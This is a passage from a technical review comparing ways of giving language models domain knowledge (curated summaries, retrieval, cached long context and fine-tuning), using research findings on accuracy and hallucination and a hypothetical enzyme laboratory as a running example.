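All three models did worse with their own guidance than with none, but this is weak evidence that the content did the damage. In 10 of 12 runs examined with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the agent never opened the guidance, so the content can't have affected the result. With Claude, writing the guidance sometimes took effort away from the task. According to *SoK*, a survey of such guidance by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark found a loss of only 1.3 points. The gain from expert guidance in that version was 16.2 points, almost the same as in the later one. The benefit of expert text is therefore much better established than the harm from text that models write for themselves.

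The agents that did use their own guidance tended to trust it. In a task about a scanned object, the guidance stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion. In both runs the agent used the conversion without question, and the resulting mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert guidance for the same task warned against assuming millimetres. The organisers later changed the test to accept millimetres too, so the mistake was understandable.

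### Choosing the right guidance

The agents in SkillsBench received guidance already matched to the task. Liu and colleagues took 84 of the same tasks and made the agents do more of the matching themselves. In the hardest condition, the agents searched about 34,000 publicly shared guides, after the team had excluded those written for these tasks. A dash marks a value that the paper shows only in a chart.

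| Guidance available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert guides, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Expert guides, opened if the agent chose to | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| The same, mixed with distracting guides | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| Whatever the agent found, expert guides included | 40.1% | 33.5% | – |
| Whatever the agent found, expert guides left out | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
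| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain fell from 20 points to 3, and the other two models ended slightly below their scores without guidance. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant guidance can mislead weaker models. But with 252 runs in each condition, differences of one to three points could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that guidance written for other purposes didn't help much.

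Agents often ignored good guidance that was available to them. Claude opened all the expert guides in 49% of runs when opening them was optional, and in 31% when distracting guides were mixed in. Opening the guides was not enough to improve scores. Kimi opened them much more often than Claude did, but it scored the same whether or not it was required to open them.

The laboratory avoids the first problem because every prompt contains all ten summaries, a setup closest to the top row of the table. The table also gives the staff a reason not to add loosely related papers in case one is useful.

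Text that a model has edited can help if the model adapts existing material to a specific task. On a separate set of general computing tasks with no expert guidance, Liu and colleagues had Claude search for guides and adapt them to the task before starting. Its success rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5%. The experiment combined searching and editing, so the result doesn't show how much the editing contributed.

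*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to compare chosen and supplied guidance in a setting closer to laboratory work. It covers materials science and biology and includes current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. It has only four tasks so far, and the team has not yet published results.

### Irrelevant and false text

Li and colleagues point out that they had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of their gain could come from adding text of any kind. Yao, Bastani and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, and also tested deliberately false text.

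Yao and colleagues' system uses a language model to choose treatments for individual patients. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The model first searches medical textbooks and databases and writes a short statement of the relevant knowledge, which stays in every later prompt. It then proposes a batch of treatments, receives a score for each and uses the scores to improve its proposals. The scores come from a statistical model trained on a different group of patients, so they are informative but biased. A second function, which the language model has no access to, rates the final choice. They ran the system for 100 patients on each of five tasks.

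They then changed where the knowledge came from:

- the medical sources
- the language model's own memory
- random abstracts of machine-learning papers
- false medical statements, which a doctor and a senior medical student confirmed were wrong
- no knowledge at all

The medical sources gave the best results. Knowledge from the model's own memory was no better than none on many of the tasks, especially the three harder ones. The machine-learning abstracts made the final treatments worse, which counts against the idea that any additional text helps. The false statements made results significantly worse on all five tasks. One of them cited an invented clinical trial and recommended a starting dose of 14 mg of warfarin a day for a group of patients, while the usual range is 5 to 10 mg.

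A related comparison shows how much the medical knowledge contributed:

| Task | No knowledge | Medical knowledge | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weekly warfarin dose (mg) | 2.16 | 1.36 | Lower |
| Viral load under HIV treatment | 4.57 | 4.50 | Lower |
| Breast cancer, months to next treatment or death | 55.9 | 72.4 | Higher |
| Lung cancer, months to next treatment or death | 24.6 | 32.7 | Higher |
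| Error in predicting a drug reaction | 13.4 | 12.4 | Lower |

The improvements are clear for warfarin and the two cancers, but for HIV and drug reactions they are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. All the outcomes were calculated, since no patient received any of these treatments.

Knowledge was also less useful for warfarin than the table suggests. Two conventional optimisation methods, with no language model and no medical text, had errors of 1.36 and 1.37 mg, so the text had only made the language model about as accurate as ordinary software. When Yao and colleagues gave the same kind of knowledge to three other methods based on language models, two improved on average and the third got worse. Even the two that improved did worse on warfarin. A laboratory that has tested its summaries with only one prompt can't assume they will help equally with another.

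The system ran at a temperature of 1, and on the lung cancer task it needed a fairly high temperature to work well. It treats agreement among its proposals as a sign that the model is certain. Yao and colleagues suggest that at a low temperature the proposals agree whether or not the knowledge supports them. For the same reason, the laboratory learns very little from five identical answers at a temperature of 0.1.

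### Incomplete text

A knowledge base can be accurate and relevant and still lack the answer to a question. Suppose someone asks the laboratory's model whether calcium also protects the enzyme at 30 °C. Summary 7 covers calcium but gives a result only for 60 °C, so the model should write "not stated".

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such cases at Google with models that have since had several successors. They call a text sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it, even if that answer is false. By this definition, summary 7 is sufficient for a question about the calcium concentration even though its value of 20 mM is a typing error. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted the test questions by whether their text was sufficient, and it matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult examples.

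Adding text made the models less likely to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without text | Abstained with text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Many of the additional answers were right, so some of this change is what the text is meant to produce. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident. If so, a model given summary 7 could be more likely to invent an answer about 30 °C than one whose prompt didn't mention calcium at all. The researchers didn't test this directly, because they compared prompts with and without text rather than texts of differing relevance.

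The larger models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Often they probably knew the answer from training. In other cases they guessed between two options, or the text supplied one missing fact and the model added the rest. These answers are successes for a general assistant, but they are faithfulness errors under the laboratory's rule to use only the summaries and the table, as is the true sentence about disulfide bonds and cysteines.

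The models also gave wrong answers to some questions that the supplied text was sufficient to answer, and on such questions they were usually wrong more often than they abstained. Some of these errors came from the test itself, because the reference answer disagreed with the supplied text. In other cases the model failed to combine facts from different parts of the text.

Joren and colleagues tried two remedies. Fine-tuning models on examples with the answer "I don't know" often produced more correct answers, but the models still made up answers more often than they abstained. The other remedy leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small statistical model to decide whether to show an answer, based on the language model's stated confidence and a second model's judgement of whether the text is sufficient. Among the answers shown, the share of correct ones rose by 2 to 10 percentage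 points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The laboratory could use the sufficiency judgement alone, because it doesn't want answers from the model's memory. It would first have to check how well the judging model detects gaps in summaries about enzymes.

### Text that contradicts the model's training

The summaries are most valuable where they report something that the model doesn't already believe. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested this case in *Task Matters*. They first asked each model the same question in several ways and kept only the beliefs that it stated consistently. They then prepared three kinds of passage: one that agreed with the belief, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it implausibly. If a model believed that asteroid debris had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible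 one to a dance party.

The models had to use these passages in different tasks. When a passage contradicted what the models had learned, they did worse on every task that needed knowledge, but it hardly affected how well they copied a sentence out of the passage.

Instructing a model to use only the passage or only its memory reduces the influence of the other source but doesn't remove it. When GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the study, was told to answer only from the passage, it still relied on its memory, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that it agreed with. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it still relied on the passage, giving its original answer in 89.2% of cases after a passage that agreed with that answer, 71.8% after an implausible contradiction and 33.7% after a plausible one.

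Earlier experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether models follow the supplied text or what they learned in training. As Sun and colleagues describe them, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models keep to their training, while Xie and colleagues (2023) found that models often change their answer when the text is coherent and convincing. GPT-5.2 changed most of its answers when given a believable passage, even against instructions, but few when the passage was unbelievable, which suggests that both findings can be right. Tests that replace the right answer with a random name, like the one Shi and colleagues used for context-aware decoding, can produce implausible text. The models had also changed a lot between these studies, so plausibility may not fully explain the difference.

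The model may therefore give too little weight to the most surprising findings in the laboratory's summaries, even when they are correct. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage in the prompt, or asking the model to give reasons, made the model rely more on the passage. This improved results on tasks that depended on the text but worsened them on tasks that depended on the model's memory. The laboratory's task depends on the text, so the laboratory could repeat an unexpected finding next to the question, although this would also give more weight to any mistake in that summary.

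The wording of a summary may also matter. In another study that Sun and colleagues describe, Kortukov and colleagues (2024) found that models accept corrections from real documents more readily than artificial tests suggest. However, models were more likely to keep their original answer if it appeared somewhere in the text. A summary that quotes the textbook value in order to reject it could have this effect, so it would be safer to state only the new value.

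### Data that contradict the text

The conflicts discussed so far are between the supplied text and the model's memory. The laboratory's table could also conflict with its summaries. Summary 3 suggests that variants with the added bond will keep more of their activity. If the measurements showed the opposite, the model might report them incorrectly.

Few experiments have tested this directly. Cuccarese's comparison of named and coded genes comes close, because it shows outside beliefs changing how a model ranks measured data. But those beliefs came from the model's training, not the prompt, and the data were not chosen to contradict them.

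The experiment with false medical statements offers some indirect evidence. The model's prompt held both the false text and a growing table of treatments with their scores. Given enough weight, the scores could have shown, for instance, that high doses of warfarin did badly. The final treatments were still worse on every task than those produced with true knowledge, so the scores didn't make up for the false text. This isn't a clean test, since the scores were biased and the model was small.

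The laboratory can run a better test on its own prompt in a few minutes by swapping the measurements of V1 and V2. V1, which lacks the added bond, then keeps 74 of its 98 units of activity, and V2 keeps 31 of its 112. The right answer to the question about the most heat-resistant variant is now V1, and the model's answer should add that summary 3 doesn't explain the result. If the answer is still V2, or includes an invented reason why V1 fits the literature, the summaries have too much influence on how the model reads the table. Running the altered table without summary 3 would show whether that summary is the cause. Several swaps with different variants would be more convincing than one, because a model can also misread a table for reasons unrelated to the summaries.

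### Errors in the summaries themselves

All these methods depend on accurate summaries, and models tend to overstate findings when they summarise papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the papers did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people in a direct comparison. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all the models tested have since had successors. Peters and Chin-Yee mention a lower temperature as one possible remedy.

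Such errors are easy to miss because every fact in the summary may be recognisable from the paper. Suppose a study found that 2 mM calcium slowed the loss of activity in two variants at 60 °C. The summary "Calcium protects the enzyme from heat" leaves out the concentration, the variants and the temperature. A check for fabricated findings, like the one that put the automated review pipeline's rate below 0.5%, might well miss these omissions. The main model would then apply the broader claim to V1–V4, and its answer would be faithful to the summary.

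In the study by Yao and colleagues, the doctor and the medical student read some of the knowledge statements that GPT-4o mini had written about warfarin. They found nothing wrong with the statement for one patient, whose final dose was off by 1.24 mg a week. The statement for another patient claimed that people with one form of a gene need about 25% less warfarin than people with a second form, when they need more. That patient's dose was off by 2.32 mg. Two patients are too few to show that the false statement caused the larger error, but the difference fits the results for deliberately false text. GPT-4o mini had consulted medical textbooks and a specialised medical model before writing the statement, so good sources did not guarantee an accurate summary.

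The risk grows with the number of summaries. The lowest overgeneralisation rate among those three models was 26%. At that rate, if errors were independent, the chance that all ten of the laboratory's summaries were free of the problem would be about 5%. Ten summaries are few enough for the staff to compare each one with its paper, including the units, the conditions and the scope of the conclusion. That comparison would also catch the 20 mM in summary 7.

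## Comparisons with retrieval

The laboratory could avoid errors in its summaries by giving the model the ten papers themselves, either complete or a few passages at a time through retrieval. Several research teams have compared these two methods, and others have compared retrieval with supplying no text. Far fewer have directly tested a short, curated knowledge base against retrieval.

### Where errors enter a retrieval system

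Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, built a typical system to answer questions about two German guidelines, one on strokes and one on narrowed neck arteries. Software cut the guidelines into 770 passages and put the five most similar to each question in the prompt. Those five passages came to about 4,000 tokens, as much as all ten of the laboratory's summaries. Errors can enter at each of the four steps:

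| Step | What the software does | How an error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Cuts the documents into passages | A passage loses its table header, its units or the name of its paper |
| Indexing | Turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning | The vector represents specialised terms badly |
| Searching | Picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's | A needed passage isn't similar enough to the question |
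| Inserting | Puts those passages in the prompt | The passages are out of order or contradict each other, and the model misreads them |

With q for the question's vector and p for a passage's, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Keyword search is older and needs no vectors. It ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

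Vach and colleagues tested keyword and vector search on 384 questions that a model had written, each from a single passage. A search succeeded if that passage was among its first five results. The keyword method did best, with 82.0% of the questions, but still missed the right passage almost one time in five. The four vector methods succeeded for 34.1% to 78.4%. Vach and colleagues suspect that the models behind the vectors have a limited medical vocabulary. The test may also favour keyword search, because a model that writes a question from a passage is likely to reuse the passage's words.

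Retrieval is much harder when a question needs several passages. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested a vector search on questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. The first ten results included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

The laboratory's main question has the same difficulty. It asks for an explanation but never mentions disulfide bonds, so a search for similar text could easily miss the paper behind summary 3. A person would read the table, see that V2 has the added bond, and then look for papers about such bonds.

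A prompt that contains the whole knowledge base makes the first three steps unnecessary, so no passage is left out. But the model must find the relevant text among everything else, and in Roig's experiment fabrication usually increased with prompt length.

### Processing the text once

A model that rereads the whole knowledge base for every question repeats a lot of work. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Do RAG*, proposed cache-augmented generation to avoid this. As a model reads, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, the keys and values, and uses them when it processes later tokens. They depend on the text before the token but not on anything after it, so the knowledge base produces the same keys and values whatever question follows. The method has three phases:

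1. The model processes the knowledge base, and the software saves the keys and values in a cache.
2. For each question, the software loads the cache, and the model processes only the question and its own answer.
3. The software then deletes the entries for that question and answer, which leaves the cache ready for the next question.

The cache saves time because the model doesn't have to reread the full text. In principle, the model gives the same answer as it would after rereading, so it is as accurate as with an ordinary long prompt.

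Chan and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They used SQuAD, whose questions need a single passage, and HotPotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents. The scores measure how similar the model's answers were to reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each kind of search, the table shows the best score from four settings, which inserted between one and ten passages.

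| Questions | Length of the full text in tokens | Full text, cached | Keyword search | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 21,000 | 0.7951 | 0.7676 | 0.7582 |
| HotPotQA | 43,000 | 0.7821 | 0.7633 | 0.7432 |
| HotPotQA | 85,000 | 0.7407 | 0.7535 | 0.7409 |
| SQuAD | 21,000 | 0.7695 | 0.7616 | 0.7586 |
| SQuAD | 32,000 | 0.7383 | 0.7301 | 0.7310 |
| SQuAD | 50,000 | 0.7734 | 0.7658 | 0.7590 |

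The full text did best in five of the six tests, mostly by small margins. On the largest HotPotQA set, keyword search did best and vector search matched the full text. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that this model can effectively use only about 32,000 tokens, which could explain why it did worse with 85,000.

On that largest set, an answer took 2.3 seconds with the cache and 92 seconds when the model reprocessed the text. Keyword search was faster still, at 0.7 seconds with three passages and 1.5 with ten. The cache therefore makes a long prompt practical, but not necessarily faster than a search.

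None of these scores measures hallucination. If the reference answer is "2 mM calcium", the answer "20 mM calcium" is very similar to it but wrong by a factor of ten. A difference of 0.01 in average similarity is weak evidence about how many false statements each method produced.

### Whole documents against search

Studies of this question contradict each other, as *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) points out. This is partly because older models could read little text at once or used long prompts badly, which favoured retrieval.

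*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) was one of the first broad comparisons in which long prompts outperformed retrieval. On seven test sets, models scored higher with the full text than with five retrieved passages, by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-3.5, 7.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 for GPT-4o. On two other sets, where the texts were far too long for GPT-3.5's context window, that model did better with retrieval. When the researchers inserted more than 50 passages instead of five, retrieval scored about as well as the full text, which suggests that the five passages often lacked something the model needed.

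They sorted retrieval failures into four main types: questions that needed several steps, as the laboratory's does; questions too general for a search; long, complicated questions; and questions whose answers the text only implied.

The two methods gave identical answers to 63% of the questions, so the researchers also tried a combination. The model first received the retrieved passages and could reply "unanswerable". If it did, it received the full text. Compared with always providing the full text, this used 39% of the tokens with Gemini and 61% with GPT-4o, and the scores were only 2.2 and 0.2 points lower. The combination works only if the model replies "unanswerable" when the passages are insufficient, and models given incomplete text often answer anyway.

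Most retrieval systems insert the most similar passage first. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) instead restored the passages to their original order in the document, so that an argument or a story still made sense. With 30,000 tokens of retrieved text, GPT-4o answered 93.1% of multiple-choice questions about very long documents correctly, compared with 87.8% when the passages were ordered by similarity. Two much more elaborate retrieval systems also did worse than the original-order method. Retrieving more than 30,000 tokens brought no further gain.

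On documents of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, however, putting the full text in the prompt beat every form of retrieval, with 91.2% correct. The laboratory's 4,000 tokens are in this range, though the test used a single continuous document rather than ten separate summaries.

In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) put 162 questions about the safe use of three factory machines to GPT-5.4 mini and nano. The models answered 73.1% correctly with all three manuals in the prompt (about 248,000 tokens), 65.4% with vector search and about 61% with keyword search. The full manuals led to a correct answer in 52 cases where vector search failed, but the reverse happened in 27, so more text sometimes hurt. Response times didn't differ significantly.

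A model judge graded the answers, and it sometimes marked a response wrong for stating that the manuals didn't contain the answer, even when this was true. The laboratory would want to reward such responses. The problem affected all the methods, but because of it, the scores don't show which one led to less fabrication.

Banerjee and colleagues ran a test that looks more like the laboratory's choice. Each question was about one research paper in a collection of eleven, and the other ten were distractions. The question identified the paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. The models received either all eleven papers or three paragraphs that a search had found. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, that a model judge gave their responses to the 38 questions that had an answer.

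| Model | All eleven papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

All five models did better with the complete papers. The smallest lead, 0.05, amounts to only two more correct answers on the 38 questions, but three open-weight models showed the same pattern in a test of 200 questions. Restoring the titles and abstracts helped four of the five models, which supports the idea that splitting removes information about where a passage comes from. Retrieving more than three paragraphs might also have closed some of the gap.

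The retrieval versions declined to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% for the complete papers. Declining is safer than fabricating an answer, but it made retrieval look better than it was when Banerjee and colleagues included the unanswerable questions, because declining is the correct response to those.

In a second test, on the news questions, the gap was much larger. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly with whole articles and 60% with retrieval. But the two methods weren't tested on equal terms, because the whole-article prompts always contained the right articles plus 20 others, while retrieval had to search all 609. The result therefore shows how much a difficult search can reduce accuracy.

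### Evidence from clinical guidelines

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, compared supplying a small knowledge base in full with retrieving parts of it. They asked Llama 3 8B whether intensive care notes contained stigmatising language about addiction, such as "alcohol abuse". One prompt included all 14 entries of a guideline from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). The other included only the five entries most similar to the note.

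The two prompts did about equally well on the full set of 11,586 notes. The prompt with the complete guideline did better on a harder subset, in which every note contained a suspect term that might be harmless in context. It also took only 3.4 seconds per note, against 46.5 with retrieval. The delay may have arisen because Sethi and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model itself to produce the vectors. It isn't typical of retrieval, since the vector search that Chan and colleagues used took less than half a second.

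The advantage on the hard notes is difficult to interpret. The researchers gave each method the guideline that worked best for it in preliminary tests, so the search used a different one, a broader list of 30 entries. They also based their labels for the notes on NIDA's guidance, which may have favoured the prompt that contained it. The model only had to answer yes or no, so the study didn't test whether either prompt reduced hallucination. Still, the study gives no reason to add a search to a knowledge base of 14 entries or ten summaries.

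The other clinical studies compared retrieval with no guideline at all, so they are better evidence for supplying text than for searching it. In the study by Vach and colleagues, two specialists rated answers to 85 questions without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o mini got 20.0% right without the guidelines and 57.6% with retrieval, while the share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The remaining answers were inaccurate but not harmful. All the models ran at temperature 0.

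Four models with retrieval produced 50 wrong answers between them, and Vach and colleagues traced 40 of these (80%) to retrieval. Some passages weren't specific enough, so a model confused surgery on the artery with inserting a stent. In other cases the information was scattered or a table had become unreadable. The models misread or went beyond adequate passages in only eight cases. Putting the complete guidelines in the prompt would prevent missed passages, but it wouldn't repair a table that the software garbled when extracting the text.

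Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, found a similar improvement in neurology. GPT-4o's share of correct answers rose from 60% to 87% when it could search the guidelines. With the search, it got 92% of direct questions right but only 82% of those that described a patient. Masanneck and colleagues think the search was less precise for the patient cases because their wording was less like that of the guidelines. A laboratory's questions about its own variants may also be worded differently from published papers.

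*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* has the best design of these studies, because it ran each of five models on the same 50 questions about oral cancer with and without guideline access. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, counted an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or made up details. The rate fell from 42% to 4% on average:

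| Model | Hallucinated answers without and with the guideline | Accuracy without and with the guideline (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | from 26% to 2% | from 4.08 to 4.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | from 36% to 4% | from 3.40 to 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | from 64% to 4% | from 3.52 to 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | from 58% to 6% | from 3.62 to 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | from 28% to 4% | from 4.18 to 4.48 |

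Both versions ran at a temperature of 0.2, so low temperature alone still left hallucinations in 42% of the answers. Accuracy improved clearly for the three weaker models, but the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant.

The 42% may be higher than in ordinary use, because the prompt asked for the official grade of each recommendation where possible, which a model without the guideline has to remember or invent. The count also depends on who flags the answers. In an earlier round, human reviewers flagged only 1.3% of the answers Mistral gave without the guideline, while the judge flagged 36%. The researchers had tried to hide from the reviewers which answers came from retrieval, but the reviewers could tell 98.5% of the time, so their ratings can't establish which count is right.

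In a further test, the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline without a search. Its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96 and its hallucination rate fell from 2% to zero. This is close to what a well-curated knowledge base should achieve, but the result is for one model, and the laboratory can't know in advance which text every question will need.

### Choosing between the methods

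The size of the collection matters most. The 609 news articles contain about 1.2 million tokens, more than the 1.05 million that GPT-5.5 can take, so retrieval is necessary. Below that limit, there is no fixed size at which retrieval becomes better. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with 85,000 tokens of full text than with keyword search, while GPT-5.4 mini did better with 248,000 tokens of full text.

For questions that require synthesis, putting everything in the prompt works better than retrieval, because a search rarely finds every passage needed. But combining documents is also the skill that declined most in Roig's longest prompts. A short knowledge base avoids both problems if it contains the necessary facts.

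Condensing a text can remove those facts. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared complete records of conversations with short facts that a small model extracted from them. In one test, the extraction reduced about 101,600 tokens to 2,909. A search then picked the facts for each question, and GPT-5 mini answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% when it had the complete record. The laboratory condenses its papers almost as much, from about 100,000 tokens to 4,000. Unlike the extracting model, its staff know which questions they want to ask, and they don't need a search afterwards. They will probably still lose some answers, and could check by asking the same questions with the full papers in the prompt.

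Cost depends on how often people reuse the text. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, a question cost about 12 cents with the full manuals and half a cent with vector search, a 26-fold difference. Those figures are consistent with paying full price for every token. According to Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, OpenAI and Anthropic charge 90% less for text they have recently processed if it comes at the start of the prompt. With that discount, the full manuals would cost about three times as much as retrieval on GPT-5.4 mini. Reuse hardly matters for the laboratory, because 4,000 tokens cost only 0.3 cents at that model's full price, and the retrieval prompts that Hamilton and colleagues used were twice as long.

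The discount depends on the order of the prompt, because a stored cache is normally reusable only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text, as *SAFE-KV* (2026) explains. Retrieval benefits much less because it inserts different passages each time. *Using Span Queries to Optimize for Cache and Attention Locality* (2025) describes how the reusable share approaches zero as the retrieved text gets longer. The laboratory's prompt already has a suitable order, with the instruction and summaries first and the table and question last.

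Retrieval works better for data that changes often, because the software only has to split and index the changed documents again. Agrawal and Kumar (2025) point out in *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration* that a stored cache remains out of date until someone rebuilds it. Any edit also invalidates everything after it in the cache. Rebuilding takes moments for ten summaries, but it could cancel the savings for a large collection that changes several times a day. Putting the text that changes most often at the end of the knowledge base reduces the problem.

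Both methods can help a reader trace a claim, but neither guarantees a correct citation. Masanneck and colleagues found that 14% of GPT-4o's answers included a fabricated source when it had retrieved passages, down from 42% without them. Banerjee and colleagues numbered every line of a long prompt and told the models to list the lines that supported each answer. When an answer depended on two separate facts, GPT-5 cited each more than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact in 65% of cases and the second in 21%. Asking for line numbers also raised some models' accuracy on very long texts by 9 to 19 points.

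The laboratory could number its summaries and ask the model to cite a number after each claim. With ten summaries, the staff could check every citation by eye. But a citation of summary 7 would only lead back to the mistyped 20 mM, while retrieval from the papers could show the reader the original sentence.

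## Comparisons with domain training

Domain training puts the field's findings into the model's weights, which avoids missed passages and long prompts but makes the findings harder to correct and trace.

### What training changes

For continued pretraining, the laboratory would supply the plain text of its ten papers. For fine-tuning, it would need pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as the question "Which ion slowed the loss of activity?" and the answer "Calcium, at 2 mM". With z for a document, x for a question and y for its answer, training adjusts the weights θ to make one of these sums as small as possible:

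- Continued pretraining: −Σⱼ log p(zⱼ | z₁ … zⱼ₋₁; θ)
- Fine-tuning: −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁; θ)

The first sum weights every token in the document equally, so the tokens in a paper's acknowledgements count as much as those reporting a calcium concentration. Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, see this as a weakness of the method. The second sum counts only the tokens in the answer, but someone has to write the question-and-answer pairs.

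Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, which at a typical setting (rank 8) have about 66,000 weights in total, or 0.4% as many.

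### Costs, corrections and sources

Training on a small collection takes little computing time. Nie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 51,500 tokens of news, about half the length of the laboratory's ten full papers. Continued pretraining took 0.3 hours on one graphics processor and fine-tuning took 0.8 hours. With 93 million tokens of legal text, continued pretraining took 27 hours. Industrial projects are far larger. In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 96 processors at once for the smaller of their two models. The laboratory would spend most of its effort on writing question–answer pairs and testing the result.

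Correcting an error after training is harder than the training itself. In the prompt, the staff can fix the mistyped 20 mM by deleting a zero. In a trained model, no single weight holds that number, because each training step slightly changes a great many weights, and each weight also affects answers on other subjects. The staff would have to correct the training text, train again from the original model and repeat their tests. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) points out that a model's knowledge is frozen after its last fine-tuning update, and describes a system that adds retrieval to a fine-tuned model partly for that reason.

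Tracing an answer to its source has the same difficulty. A trained model can write "according to summary 7", but it predicts those words like any others, so they don't show where the claim came from.

### Early evidence on new facts

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. It compared retrieval from Wikipedia articles with continued pretraining on the same articles. One version of the training also included ten paraphrases of each passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

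| Model | Unchanged | Trained on the articles | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval alone | Paraphrase training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval did far better than training for every model, and training a model before giving it retrieved passages made it worse. Adding paraphrases to the training data helped, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models handle facts badly that appear only once in that data. Most findings in the laboratory's papers probably appear in one or two places, so the staff would have to generate many paraphrases of each.

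The test was favourable to retrieval. GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the collection, with instructions to make it specific enough to stand alone, so a search can find the passage fairly easily. The laboratory's question about V2, which never mentions disulfide bonds, is harder to match to a paper.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how learning new facts affects what a model already knows. They first tested Google's PaLM 2-S, a model now several generations old, by asking each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected one answer by greedy decoding and 16 at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the facts. For another 17%, greedy decoding always gave a wrong answer but sampling sometimes gave the right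 one, much as in the earlier example, where low temperature favours magnesium over calcium.

They then fine-tuned the model on question–answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its test accuracy fell roughly in proportion:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

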